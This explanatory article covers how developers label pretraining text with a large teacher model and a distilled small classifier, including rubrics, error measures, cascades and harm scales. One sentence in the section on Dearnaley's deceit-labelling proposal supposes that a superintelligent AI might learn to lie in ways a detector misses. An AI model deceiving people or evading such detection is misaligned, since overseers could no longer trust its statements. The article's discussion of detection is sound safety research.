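# Labelling pretraining text with a large model and a small distilled classifier: quality control, human checks and the spread of errors

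## What the method is and how its labels are scored

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers repeatedly adjust it to better predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing, the *pretraining corpus*. Later stages of training turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, but most of its knowledge comes from the corpus.

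Most of a typical corpus is web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. Books, scientific papers and computer code make up much of the rest. Marin, a project that builds language models in the open, drew on 152 open datasets for its most recent large run. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, counts 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens in them before any cleaning. A person who spent one minute on each document, without stopping, would need about 35,600 years. Reflection trained its Beam model on a similar amount of text, 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

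Developers still have to decide which text to include in the training data. Some pages are gibberish or lists of keywords, while others contain worked mathematics that could be worth including several times. Hand-written rules help remove the junk. A common one drops pages on which few lines end with a punctuation mark, but no rule about punctuation can separate a good explanation from a bad one, or a friendly argument from a vicious one. A large language model can often make these distinctions if it is given written criteria, but running it on billions of documents is expensive.

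A large model, the *teacher*, labels a sample of documents by following written instructions, the *rubric*. Developers then train a small model, the *student*, to reproduce the teacher's labels, and the student labels the whole corpus.

### One page, from rubric to decision

The best-known public example is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) extracted it from FineWeb, their 15-trillion-token collection of cleaned Common Crawl pages. Suppose a FineWeb page explains the water cycle to ten-year-olds, with advertisements down the side.

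The rubric is a scale from 0 to 5, with one point added for each criterion a page meets. The first point is for offering some basic information on an educational topic, even if the page also contains advertisements. The second is for covering material that belongs in education, even superficially. The third is for coherent text that introduces concepts from the school curriculum. A page earns the fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises and solutions, and contains very little off-topic material. The fifth is for outstanding teaching material. The water-cycle page should score 3.

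Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the teacher. It has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough guide to how much computation the model needs. They gave the teacher each page with the rubric and prompted it to write a justification of up to 100 words, followed by the score. The teacher scored 460,000 pages this way. If the water-cycle page is among them, its score of 3 becomes a training example for the student.

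The student consists of an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a linear formula that turns the list into a single score. For nearly every page in FineWeb, the student's score is the only one. The developers round it to a whole number and keep the page if the result is at least 3, the *threshold*, so a page that scores 2.7 is kept. This filter kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

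The bluntest use of a label is to remove documents, but developers can also use labels to change how often a document appears in training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes repeating text more often the higher its quality score. The developers' small test models did better when trained this way than when trained on text selected by a flat cut-off. Marin also uses quality labels to help set how often it samples each kind of text during training.

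Tagging keeps a document in the training data and adds its label to the text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a special warning token through every passage labelled unsafe, but never through safe text, so that the model learns to associate the token with unsafe text. Developers can go further and insert a comment. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over roughly 500 million documents. They inserted a short first-person reflection into each document that scored 3 or more on a 0-to-5 scale of harm. Another model, which had been given a set of values, wrote the reflections. They also added reflections to an equal quantity of harmless text, so that the reflections would not appear only alongside harmful text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses a variant that splits every document into segments and adds a safety reflection to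 each segment.

A wrong label can originate in the rubric, the teacher or the student, and the remedy depends on which. The rubric may define something other than what the developers want. Penedo and colleagues aimed theirs at grade-school and middle-school knowledge to keep the teacher from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. An excellent graduate lecture on thermodynamics will therefore score low even if both models apply the rubric perfectly. The teacher can misapply a sound rubric, for instance by marking a page as insulting because it quotes an insult to criticise it. The student can fail to detect a property that the teacher labelled correctly, typically because the student's score depends on something easier to detect, such as swear words, that happened to accompany the property in the sample.

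Published test results often cover only some sources of error. The FineWeb-Edu student reached an F1 score (defined below) of 82%, but Penedo and colleagues computed that figure against 50,000 of the teacher's own scores. It therefore measures the student's errors in reproducing those scores, and would not reveal a mistake in the rubric or one that the teacher makes consistently.

### Why a small model does most of the labelling

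In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted only the elementary-school material in FineWeb-Edu. They estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million, even though it is less than a tenth the size of FineWeb.

In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a web corpus with labels for topic, page type and quality, the student was also much faster than the teacher. The company Essential AI used a 32-billion-parameter teacher that labels 1.4 documents a second on one GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models. Its half-billion-parameter student labels about 70. Surprisingly little of that gain comes from shrinking the model, since the small model was only 3.6 times as fast with the teacher's long instructions and long answers. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 gave another factor of ten, and leaving out the instructions, which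 the student no longer needs after training, gave a further 1.4. Labelling 23.6 billion documents took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 512 GPUs. The teacher would have needed a little over a year on the same machines.

Even a fairly small model needs a lot of GPU time at this scale. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter annotator takes about 10.3 hours to label a million documents on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. At that rate, labelling the 18.71 billion documents in Marin's starting collection would take about 193,000 GPU-hours, or 22 years on a single H100.

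The lighter alternatives need much less compute. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 H100-hours to run their embedding-based classifier over 15 trillion tokens. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small language models, gives about the same figure for classifiers that use a language model. It also reports that fastText, a very fast classifier that works from words and short word sequences, takes under 1,000 hours to process the same number of tokens on one server with 80 ordinary processors and no GPU. The following figures scale all of these rates to Marin's collection.

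| Annotator | Rate from | Time for 18.71 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter teacher | *Essential-Web v1.0* | 3.7 million GPU-hours |
| 4-billion-parameter annotator | Idahl and colleagues | 193,000 GPU-hours |
| 0.5-billion-parameter student | *Essential-Web v1.0* | 74,000 GPU-hours |
| Embedding model with a linear formula | Penedo and colleagues | 10,100 GPU-hours |
| fastText | *MiniCPM4* | under 1,700 server-hours, no GPU |

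These numbers are rough because the GPUs differ, documents vary in length, and the annotators do not all produce the same output. The 4-billion-parameter model fills in eighteen properties for each document, while the embedding-based classifier gives one score. Still, a developer who needs only one score pays about a nineteenth of the price by choosing the embedding-based classifier. Developers can also combine cheap and expensive classifiers. Li and colleagues ran fastText first, then used a classifier fifty times as expensive on only about 266 million documents.

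### Measuring how often the labels are right

Suppose the property is a hostile tone. Of 10,000 documents, 200 are hostile, so the *prevalence* is 2%. The student correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is nearly useless as a measure when the property is rare. The student labels 180 + 9,310 documents correctly, which gives it an accuracy of 94.9%, but a labeller that never flags anything would score 98%.

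*Recall* is the share of hostile documents that the student flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are hostile, here 180 out of 670, or 27%. A developer who deletes everything this student flags removes nearly all the hostile documents, but also almost three harmless documents for each hostile one. *F1* combines recall and precision as twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.41, which is closer to the precision than to the recall.

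Precision depends heavily on prevalence. The student wrongly flags 5% of the harmless documents. If 2,000 of the 10,000 documents had been hostile, the same error rates would have given 1,800 correct flags and 400 wrong ones, for a precision of 82%. Developers may be tempted to add hostile examples to a test collection when real ones are scarce, but a test on that collection will overestimate the student's precision on the corpus.

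Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Essential AI ran a simple fastText classifier for mathematics on a large sample of Common Crawl and checked it against pages from 42 websites that people had vetted as mathematical. With the threshold at 0.5, it found 74.6% of those pages and kept 3.8% of the sample. At 0.1, it found 98.5% of them but kept 47.9% of the sample, most of which could not have been mathematics because very little of the web is. Li and colleagues favoured precision. On test passages with known school grades, their filter let through none of the material above elementary level, but only about 35% of the elementary material. They accepted this loss because they wanted a corpus with a sharp boundary and had more text than they needed.

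*Cohen's kappa* deals with the problem of the labeller that never flags anything. It compares the observed rate of agreement, P_o, with the rate P_e that two annotators would reach by chance if each kept to its own overall share of flags:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

In the example, P_o is 0.949. The student flags 6.7% of documents and 2% are hostile, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.067 × 0.02 + 0.933 × 0.98 = 0.916. Kappa is then 0.033 / 0.084, or about 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The labeller that never flags a document gets exactly 0.

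Plain kappa is too crude for ordered scores, such as 0 to 5, because it penalizes a 2 in place of a 3 as heavily as a 0 in place of a 5. *Quadratic weighted kappa*, which Idahl and colleagues use for their ordered properties, weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so the first error counts as 1 and the second as 25. The final score is 1 minus the ratio of the weighted total to the total expected by chance.

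This is sensible, but it can hide the errors that matter most when the scores are then cut at a threshold. Suppose the 10,000 documents have true hostility scores from 0 to 5, with 3 or more counting as hostile: 8,000 score 0, 1,000 score 1, 800 score 2, 150 score 3, 40 score 4 and 10 score 5. Suppose also that the 490 wrong flags are all 2s that the student scored as 3, the 20 misses are all 3s that it scored as 2, and its other scores are correct. Quadratic weighted kappa is then 0.96, which is close to perfect. If the wrong flags are instead 0s that the student scored as 5, kappa drops to 0.42. In both cases the student flags 670 documents, of which 27% are hostile. A developer who plans to cut at 3 needs the precision and recall at 3, whatever the weighted kappa is.

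All of these measures compare the student's labels with *reference labels*, which are treated as correct. The example stipulated which 200 documents were hostile, but in a real corpus someone has to decide. Developers disagree about who that should be and whether this comparison is the right test. Some consider an annotator good enough if using its labels produces a better pretrained model. Others consider it good enough if its labels match those that a stronger model gives under the same rubric. Still others require its labels to match the judgment of people who have read the documents.

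## How the small annotator is trained

Developers mostly build the annotator by taking FineWeb-Edu's method and changing a step or two. Hugging Face, where Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, reused the method for *FinePDFs-Edu*, which holds more than 350 billion tokens of educational text from PDFs in 69 languages. The text was chosen with the help of a newer teacher model, Qwen3-235B.

### The FineWeb-Edu recipe

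According to Hugging Face's online report *FineWeb*, the developers chose a teacher by comparing two Mixtral models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and a jury that pooled the scores of all three. They found Llama alone the most reliable. They also tried several scoring formats, and the additive scale, on which the teacher decides on each point separately, worked better than a single overall rating.

The teacher scored pages drawn at random from one Common Crawl snapshot. Penedo and colleagues trained the student on 410,000 of these labels and held back the other 50,000 for testing. If e(x) is the list of numbers that the embedding model produces for a page x, the student's linear formula is:

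score(x) = w · e(x) + b

The developers trained only the weights w and the constant b, in 20 passes through the labels, and left the embedding model unchanged. This takes very little compute, but the student can only learn to detect a property if a weighted sum of the embedding model's outputs can measure it. They saved the version with the highest F1 on the held-out pages, the 82% mentioned earlier.

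That figure probably flatters the filter. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the web page that accompanies the published student, sets the teacher's scores against the student's for 46,867 held-out pages. With a cut at 3, the counts come to this:

| | Student scores 3 or more | Student scores below 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher scored 3 or more | 2,679 | 1,660 | 4,339 |
| Teacher scored below 3 | 834 | 41,694 | 42,528 |
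| Total | 3,513 | 43,354 | 46,867 |

For the educational pages, precision is 76%, recall 62% and F1 68%. A recall of 62% means that the student drops almost two in five of the pages the teacher would have kept. For the other pages F1 is 97%, which is easy to reach when they make up 91% of the total. The average of the two F1 scores is 83%, so the published 82% is most likely an average of this kind.

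In 2,230 of these 2,494 errors, one model scored the page 2 and the other scored it 3. Hugging Face attributes the disagreement mostly to noise in the teacher's labels, which is plausible for pages so close to the cutoff.

To choose the threshold, the developers trained small language models on 8 billion tokens selected at each setting. Thresholds above 3 improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but made them much worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. The developers settled on 3, which keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, but also published a version with a threshold of 2, which keeps 5.4 trillion.

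Penedo and colleagues then trained two identical models with just under 2 billion parameters, one on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb and the other on 350 billion from FineWeb-Edu. The educational text raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, from 33% to 37%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the margin over guessing grew by half. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu passed 33% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on this test, needed about 300 billion. The score on HellaSwag, another benchmark, fell slightly.

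### Sampling when the property is rare

A random sample was good enough for FineWeb-Edu because about 9% of pages scored 3 or more, which gives the student tens of thousands of examples. A property found on one page in a thousand would give it only 460 examples. The top of FineWeb-Edu's scale has this problem, as the teacher gave a 5 to only 125 of the held-out pages and the student gave a 5 to just one of those.

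One remedy is to discard most of the irrelevant text before the teacher labels anything. To collect French medical text, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, first ran a ready-made topic classifier over three web collections, which cut each to under a tenth of its size. They then labelled the remaining documents for medical subfield and educational value, using a smaller teacher model for a large number of labels and a larger one for better labels in a second round of training. Any such prefilter can discard relevant text before it reaches the teacher. If the topic classifier misses a medical page, that page is lost, and tests run on the remaining text will not reveal the loss.

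A sample enriched with positives also inflates the student's probabilities. Suppose half the training examples are hostile, but only 2% of the corpus is. A student that has learned its sample perfectly will then give a probability of 0.9 to documents that are hostile only about 15% of the time in the corpus. The correction is to multiply the student's odds by the odds that a document in the corpus is hostile, and divide by the same odds in the sample. Here that gives 9 × (0.02/0.98) / (0.5/0.5) = 0.18, or a probability of 0.155. In practice, developers often choose the threshold on a sample with the natural mix instead, which has the same effect.

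The choice of negatives also matters. If every positive is a textbook page and every negative comes from one web crawl, the student can succeed by recognising the crawl. *MiniCPM4* drew its negatives from many sources and reports that this made the classifier work much better on unfamiliar kinds of text. It then trained the classifier in rounds, using the documents that one version had sorted into good and bad to train the next. It reports that this improved precision, but a consistent mistake in the first version becomes a training label for the second, so such a loop occasionally needs fresh labels from outside.

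### Scores or comparisons

With an additive rubric, the teacher scores each text on its own, and the line between a 2 and a 3 can be hazy. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) instead asked the teacher which of two texts had more of a given quality. They ranked ten documents by writing style themselves and had GPT-3.5-turbo judge the same ten. When the model compared pairs, its ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with theirs (Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order). When it scored each text from 1 to 10, the correlation was 0.61. Ignoring ties, the model agreed with them on about 40 of the 45 possible pairs when comparing texts and about 36 when scoring them. This was a tiny test with a model that is now very old, and a current teacher may well give more consistent scores.

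The comparisons still have to become one number per document. Wettig and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every text a rating s and derives the chance that the judge prefers B to A from the difference:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. The student reads each text by itself and outputs a rating. Its training loss on a pair compares P with the teacher's preference p, a number between 0 and 1:

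loss = −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

If P is too low, the next training step pushes B's rating up and A's down. The teacher judged 250,000 pairs for each of four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. The developers showed it every pair in both orders, since language models tend to favour a text because of its position, and averaged several answers. The 1.3-billion-parameter student agreed with more than 93% of the judgments held back from training.

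Comparing documents adds work only for the teacher, because the finished student rates one document at a time. The student took the equivalent of 520 H100-hours to rate 260 billion tokens, or 2 H100-hours per billion. FineWeb-Edu's student needs 0.4 H100-hours per billion, mainly because it is a much smaller model.

A drawback of the method is that the ratings have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to all of them changes none of the probabilities, so no rating corresponds to a fixed description such as "introduces concepts from the school curriculum", as a score of 3 does. This hardly matters to someone who wants the best tenth of a corpus. But a developer who wants to remove everything above a defined level of harm also has to label some documents in absolute terms, to find where that level lies on the scale.

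Wettig and colleagues sampled documents at random, which requires no threshold, with probabilities proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the document's rating. A small τ selects almost only the top-rated documents, while a large τ gives the ratings little effect. Models trained on only the highest-rated text did well on some tasks and poorly on others. With τ = 2 and ratings for educational value, average accuracy was 1.8 points higher than with uniform random selection, roughly the gain from 50% more training.

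### Regression, classification and the teacher's confidence

The developer can train the student to predict a score from 0 to 5 as a number (regression) or as a category (classification). An ordinary classifier treats the six scores as unrelated labels, so training penalizes mistaking a 5 for a 0 no more than mistaking it for a 4. Converting the scores to yes or no at the threshold loses the difference between a 2 and a 0, and fixes the threshold before anyone has tested it.

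*Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) compares the two directly. The researchers collected 500,000 Llama-3-70B labels for medical text, trained students both ways, and used the selected text in the last phase of a language model's training. Regression gave the best results. It also let them try thresholds from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and 2.5 worked best. Taking only the highest-scoring documents did worse than continuing with general text, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety among those documents.

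Regression predicts extreme scores poorly. It is usually trained to minimise the squared difference between the prediction and the label, which pushes it to predict the average label of similar pages. If pages that look alike to the student receive 5s, 4s and 3s from the teacher, the student will predict about 4 for all of them. This averaging probably explains much of FineWeb-Edu's trouble with the top score. It is harmless when the cut is at 3, but a serious flaw for anyone who wants only the 5s.

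Many properties call for a yes or a no, but the developer can still keep the teacher's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the developer can see whether it gave "yes" 55% or 99%. Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026), in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, trained small models on these probabilities. The loss is the same cross-entropy as for pairs, with p now the teacher's probability of "yes". For a document with p = 0.6, a hard label would push the student's prediction towards 1, whereas the soft label gives the lowest loss at 0.6, which preserves the teacher's uncertainty. Their system hands uncertain documents back to the teacher, and switching to hard labels raised its total cost by about 8%.

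The gain is modest, but the teacher already produces the probabilities when it labels the text. They are less informative when the teacher writes a justification before it answers, as FineWeb-Edu's did, because the justification has largely determined the answer by then. Asking several times and averaging the answers, as Wettig and colleagues did, avoids this problem but takes more computation.

### Documents longer than the student can read

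FineWeb-Edu's student takes at most 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words. Hugging Face's sample code cuts off the rest, so a long page's score depends only on its opening. A chapter that begins with a page of copyright notices will score low.

A longer input is the simplest fix. *Meta-rater* (2025) scores text for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness with ModernBERT, a newer text-reading model. *Meta-rater* compared several input lengths, and among the smaller models, the version that reads about 4,000 tokens had the highest F1. ModernBERT can take up to 8,192 tokens, but books and long reports exceed that too.

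The alternative is to score a document in chunks and combine the results. Wettig and colleagues average the chunk scores, weighted by chunk length. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) also averages chunk scores when it runs FineWeb-Edu's student on longer text. For its PDFs, Hugging Face scores chunks from the top and bottom of each document and takes the maximum. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project that removed text about dangerous biology before training, flags a document if any chunk passes the threshold, which is equivalent to thresholding the maximum.

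The two rules can give opposite answers. If one of a document's twenty chunks scores 5 and the rest score 0, the maximum is 5 and the average is 0.25. An average suits a property of the whole text, such as how well it teaches. It would be a poor choice for detecting instructions on culturing a pathogen, because nineteen harmless chunks don't make the twentieth less harmful.

But the maximum also collects false alarms. If the student wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability f, and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless document of n chunks with probability

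1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 2% and n = 20, that is 33%. Errors within one document tend to be correlated, so the real figure will be lower, but long documents are still much more likely to be wrongly flagged than short ones. A developer who tests the student on single chunks and then scores each document by its highest-scoring chunk will remove far more harmless text than they would expect from the test results.

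### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap model on everything and a costlier one on the documents that the cheap model cannot settle. If the cheap model costs c₁ per document, the costly one c₂, and a share r of the documents goes on to the second, the expected cost per document is

c₁ + r · c₂

Essential AI measured its student at about 70 documents a second and its teacher at 1.4, so a document takes 0.014 seconds of GPU time with the student and 0.71 with the teacher. If the student settles 95% of the documents and passes 5% to the teacher, the average is 0.014 + 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.05 seconds per document. This is a fourteenth of the time the teacher would take on everything, but three and a half times what the student would take alone. Most of the GPU time goes on the 5% passed to the teacher.

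Labelling documents to train and adjust the small model adds to the compute needed for the cascade. For a corpus of a billion documents, the addition is small, because 500,000 labels at 0.71 seconds each take about 100 GPU-hours, compared with about 14,000 for the cascade. Kim and colleagues worked with collections of 10,000 documents, a typical size for a database query but very small for pretraining. Their small model needed teacher labels for 12% of the collection before it could label any documents itself. At that scale, it is sometimes better not to train a student, and instead to cluster the documents by topic and have the teacher label a few from each cluster.

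Clustering works if the property follows the topic. Kim and colleagues found it efficient for picking out medical abstracts about patients under 18. It failed to pick out abstracts with enough methodological detail to judge a study's validity, because every topic includes abstracts with and without that detail. They attribute the failure to the embeddings, which compress a document into one list of numbers and can lose a negation, name or figure that the answer depends on. FineWeb-Edu's student relies on similar compression. That is probably fine for educational value, but whether a text endorses an insult or merely quotes it can depend on a few words.

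How sure must the cheap model be before its answer counts? Suppose the developer wants 90% of the final labels on 10,000 documents to match the teacher's, which allows 1,000 errors. The teacher labels a random calibration sample, and the developer checks how often the cheap model disagrees with it at each level of certainty. (Kim and colleagues measure certainty as 2 × |p − 0.5|, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a sure answer.) The results might look like this:

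| Cheap model's certainty | Documents | Error rate in the calibration sample | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 2% | 120 |
| Medium | 2,500 | 15% | 375 |
| Low | 1,500 | 40% | 600 |

Accepting everything would mean 1,095 errors, which is too many. Accepting only the first two groups would mean 495, so the developer sets the threshold below "medium" and sends 1,500 documents to the teacher. Kim and colleagues use twenty finer groups, which lets them get closer to the target and spend less.

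Measured error rates can mislead when a group contains few calibration documents. At 95% confidence, zero errors in 20 documents is compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%, while zero in 200 is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. Some earlier methods add a worst-case margin to every group, which is safe but sends the teacher more documents than necessary. Kim and colleagues instead use a weighted average of the measured rate (94%) and its upper limit (6%), so the margin is noticeable only when the sample is small. On three collections with 20 questions each, their full method met a 90% target on 95% of the questions and ran 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the best earlier method.

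An overall accuracy target does not work for a rare property, because a small model that never flags anything can meet it without the cascade sending a single document to the teacher. The developer has to set the target on recall or precision instead, and so needs a calibration sample with enough hostile documents to measure them.

In some cascades, each stage can only discard documents. LittleLearner's *LittleCurriculum Filter*, which Li and colleagues used to isolate elementary-school text, starts with a list of the ages at which people learn each word. It then applies fastText, a ModernBERT classifier and further vocabulary checks, and keeps only documents that pass every stage. This takes little compute, but the losses compound. If four stages each keep 80% of the wanted documents and make independent errors, only 41% are left. This may partly explain why the filter lost so much of the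 elementary material.

### Labelling passages and phrases

A single label can describe a long document poorly. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the example of a web page about Pokémon that opens with a neutral, technical explanation of the odds of finding a rare creature, then retells an episode of the cartoon in a casual, lighthearted tone. Their language model, Steerling-8B, makes its predictions through named concepts, so they built a labelling system called Atlas to identify the concepts in each passage of the pretraining text.

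Atlas derives its list of properties from the labelling instead of starting with a rubric. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of 150 to 256 tokens. They had a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model give each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags for subject, purpose, tone and details. They chose this model more for reliability than for intelligence, because a model that broke the required format 1% of the time would have spoiled nearly half a million chunks. The labelling produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

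They then grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters, putting "missing pet" and "missing dog" together, for example. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left roughly 33,600 concepts. They also added fixed lists of about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment. The same labelling system applied these lists to the chunks separately.

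The student is an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters and a separate output for each of these groups. For its training data, Madsen and colleagues chose about 2.9 million chunks that included a minimum number of examples of each rare concept, and held back a fifth of them for testing. The labels are all positive. A chunk without the tag "irony" may still be ironic, because nobody checked whether it was. Treating every missing tag as a negative would teach the student to miss concepts that are present, while training on the positives alone would teach it to apply every tag to every chunk. The researchers therefore added a loss designed for such data. A loss of this type first penalises the student as if all the untagged chunks were negatives, then subtracts the part of the penalty expected to come from hidden positives, with the result kept at or above zero.

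The finished student labelled 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. Its labels are noticeably worse than the teacher's. A language model rated each label's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the concepts derived from them and 2.94 for the student's predictions. Madsen and colleagues count 2 as a success, meaning that the concept is at least minimally present. They set this low bar on purpose because they wanted broad coverage. The ratings cover only labels that the student assigned, so they don't measure how many it missed.

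The human checks mostly tested the concept names. Eight annotators saw the words most typical of a concept and rated how well various names fitted it. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people averaged 3.50, while names borrowed from neighbouring concepts scored below 3. So the concepts mostly make sense to human readers, but there is little human evidence on whether a given passage has the tone that the student assigns to it. In the checks of the earlier stages, people rated the labels on samples of just 50 chunks.

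Some developers label text more finely, phrase by phrase. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to mark medical terms and scored each document by the share of its characters that fall within those terms. Anyone can inspect the marked terms, but not the basis for a bare score such as 3.4. Small medical language models trained on documents with a share of at least 10% scored 78 on a combined 0-to-100 scale, compared with 59 for models trained on text selected by the stricter of two educational-value filters and 45 for models trained on unfiltered text. The standard errors range from 6 to 15 points, so the lead over the educational filter is suggestive at best.

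*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses small models to annotate facts in pretraining text. Its language model looks facts up in an external store instead of memorising them, so the training text has to show where each fact begins and ends and include a question that the fact answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger teacher than Llama-3-70B, marked up 60,000 documents from Wikipedia and FineWeb-Edu. A ModernBERT model then learned to label each token as the beginning of a fact, inside a fact, or outside one. In "the bridge opened in May 1932", "May" would be labelled as the beginning, "1932" as inside, and everything else as outside. A second small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, writes the questions.

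ModernBERT classifies the tokens already in each document, so every marked phrase is an exact quotation. A single model could have rewritten each document with the marks added, but it might have altered the text. ModernBERT is also much faster, because it processes all the tokens at once instead of generating the whole text again.

Feldman and colleagues checked 790 of the small models' annotations in 25 Wikipedia articles, using Claude Opus 5 as the judge and looking over several of the articles themselves. The small models found 97% of the facts, and 89% of the phrases they marked were real facts that they had not already marked. When the exact phrase, question and answer must all be right, precision falls to 76% and recall to 83%. The most common error was marking something that was not a fact. Gemini, their teacher, had made only 620 annotations on the same text, so the small models mark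 phrases as facts more readily than it does.

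## Labelling text for harm, values and tone

Educational value is relatively easy to label because about 9% of FineWeb pages reach the threshold, it usually holds for most of a page, and it hardly depends on who is speaking. A clear explanation of photosynthesis is still clear when someone quotes it, whereas a threat means something different when a journalist, a judge or a novelist quotes it.

Seriously harmful text is also much rarer. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled a million FineWeb pages and marked about 0.3% as promoting hatred or violence.

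### One threat, three kinds of label

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a man wrote to a councillor, "Vote for the bypass and your house burns," that police arrested him, and that the councillor still plans to vote for the bypass.

| Label | Whole article | Quoted sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Crime, local politics | Arson, a road |
| Intent | To report a threat | To threaten |
| Tone | Neutral | Hostile |

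A topic label suits a developer who wants to find every discussion of violence. Anyone who uses it to remove threats will also remove history books, court reports and advice for people who receive threats. An intent label would keep an article that quotes a threat, but it depends on a few words such as "wrote" and "arrested", and a student model that reads the text in chunks may get the quotation without them. Tone can change from one sentence to the next, so a single tone label for the article is wrong about either the quotation or the rest of the text.

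People also disagree. One reader will find the article's last sentence neutral, while another will detect admiration for the councillor. Neither has made a mistake, so a more careful annotator would not resolve the disagreement.

### Labelling human misbehaviour sentence by sentence

Language models learn from their pretraining text how people lie and bully. In *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Dearnaley (2023) proposed labelling such behaviour, including deceit, anger, power-seeking and criminality, throughout that text. A model trained on the labelled text would learn to recognise the behaviour, and developers could then block it.

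For deceit, the labeller would mark sentences whose writer or speaker is deceiving someone or recommending deceit, but not sentences that warn against it. The rule for emotions is broader and includes descriptions of how an emotional person behaves. In the newspaper article, the labeller would mark both the quoted threat and a sentence about the man shouting at the police as anger.

Dearnaley would prompt or fine-tune GPT-4 to apply the definitions, then distil it into a cheaper student model, perhaps as part of a cascade. Someone would then inspect a sample closely to estimate how much deceit the labeller misses and what kinds. Dearnaley argues that even without distillation, running GPT-4 over the whole corpus once would cost less than training a new model of that kind on it.

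This may be feasible because the labeller only has to catch lies told by people. The people who wrote old web pages could not have adapted their writing to evade a classifier that did not yet exist, and few would have wanted to. A superintelligent AI, by contrast, might learn to lie in ways that a detector misses.

Some lies look just like honest statements. Whether "I was at home all evening" is a lie depends on facts that may not be in the text. A labeller can find deceit when the text contains evidence of it, as when a narrator reveals that a character lied or an email follows the usual pattern of a scam, but it will miss many successful lies. A person checking for false negatives will miss them too, because they have only the same text to go on. Anger is easier to label because it usually shows in the wording.

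Dearnaley concedes that developers would have to think of each category in advance and build a labeller for it, and that yes-or-no labels are a poor fit for categories without clear boundaries, such as anger. One suggested fix is to label several levels of intensity. The post is a proposal and contains no experiments.

### SafeLM's scale of harm

*Safety Pretraining* describes a harm classifier built for the training data of SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4o-mini scored the FineWeb pages that Penedo and colleagues had used to train FineWeb-Edu's student classifier, and gave a brief reason for each score. Scores run from 0 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

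| Score | Some of the criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | Suitable for everyone, including children |
| 1 | Mild profanity such as "damn"; references to alcohol |
| 2 | Minor personal insults; mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer; brief mentions of political or religious beliefs |
| 3 | Insults to social groups; non-graphic sexual content; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crimes |
| 4 | Slurs; conspiracy theories; encouragement of self-harm or violence |
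| 5 | Hate speech; violent threats; instructions for illegal acts; publishing someone's personal details |

FineWeb-Edu's teacher adds up points, but here the highest criterion that applies sets the score. The newspaper article contains a violent threat, so a teacher that applies the criteria literally will give it a 5, while one that treats the threat as a brief mention of a crime will give it a 3. The instructions tell the teacher to consider context, but no criterion separates making a threat from reporting one. The scale also mixes different kinds of content, since a page that briefly mentions someone's religion scores 2 even though such a mention isn't a milder form of hate speech.

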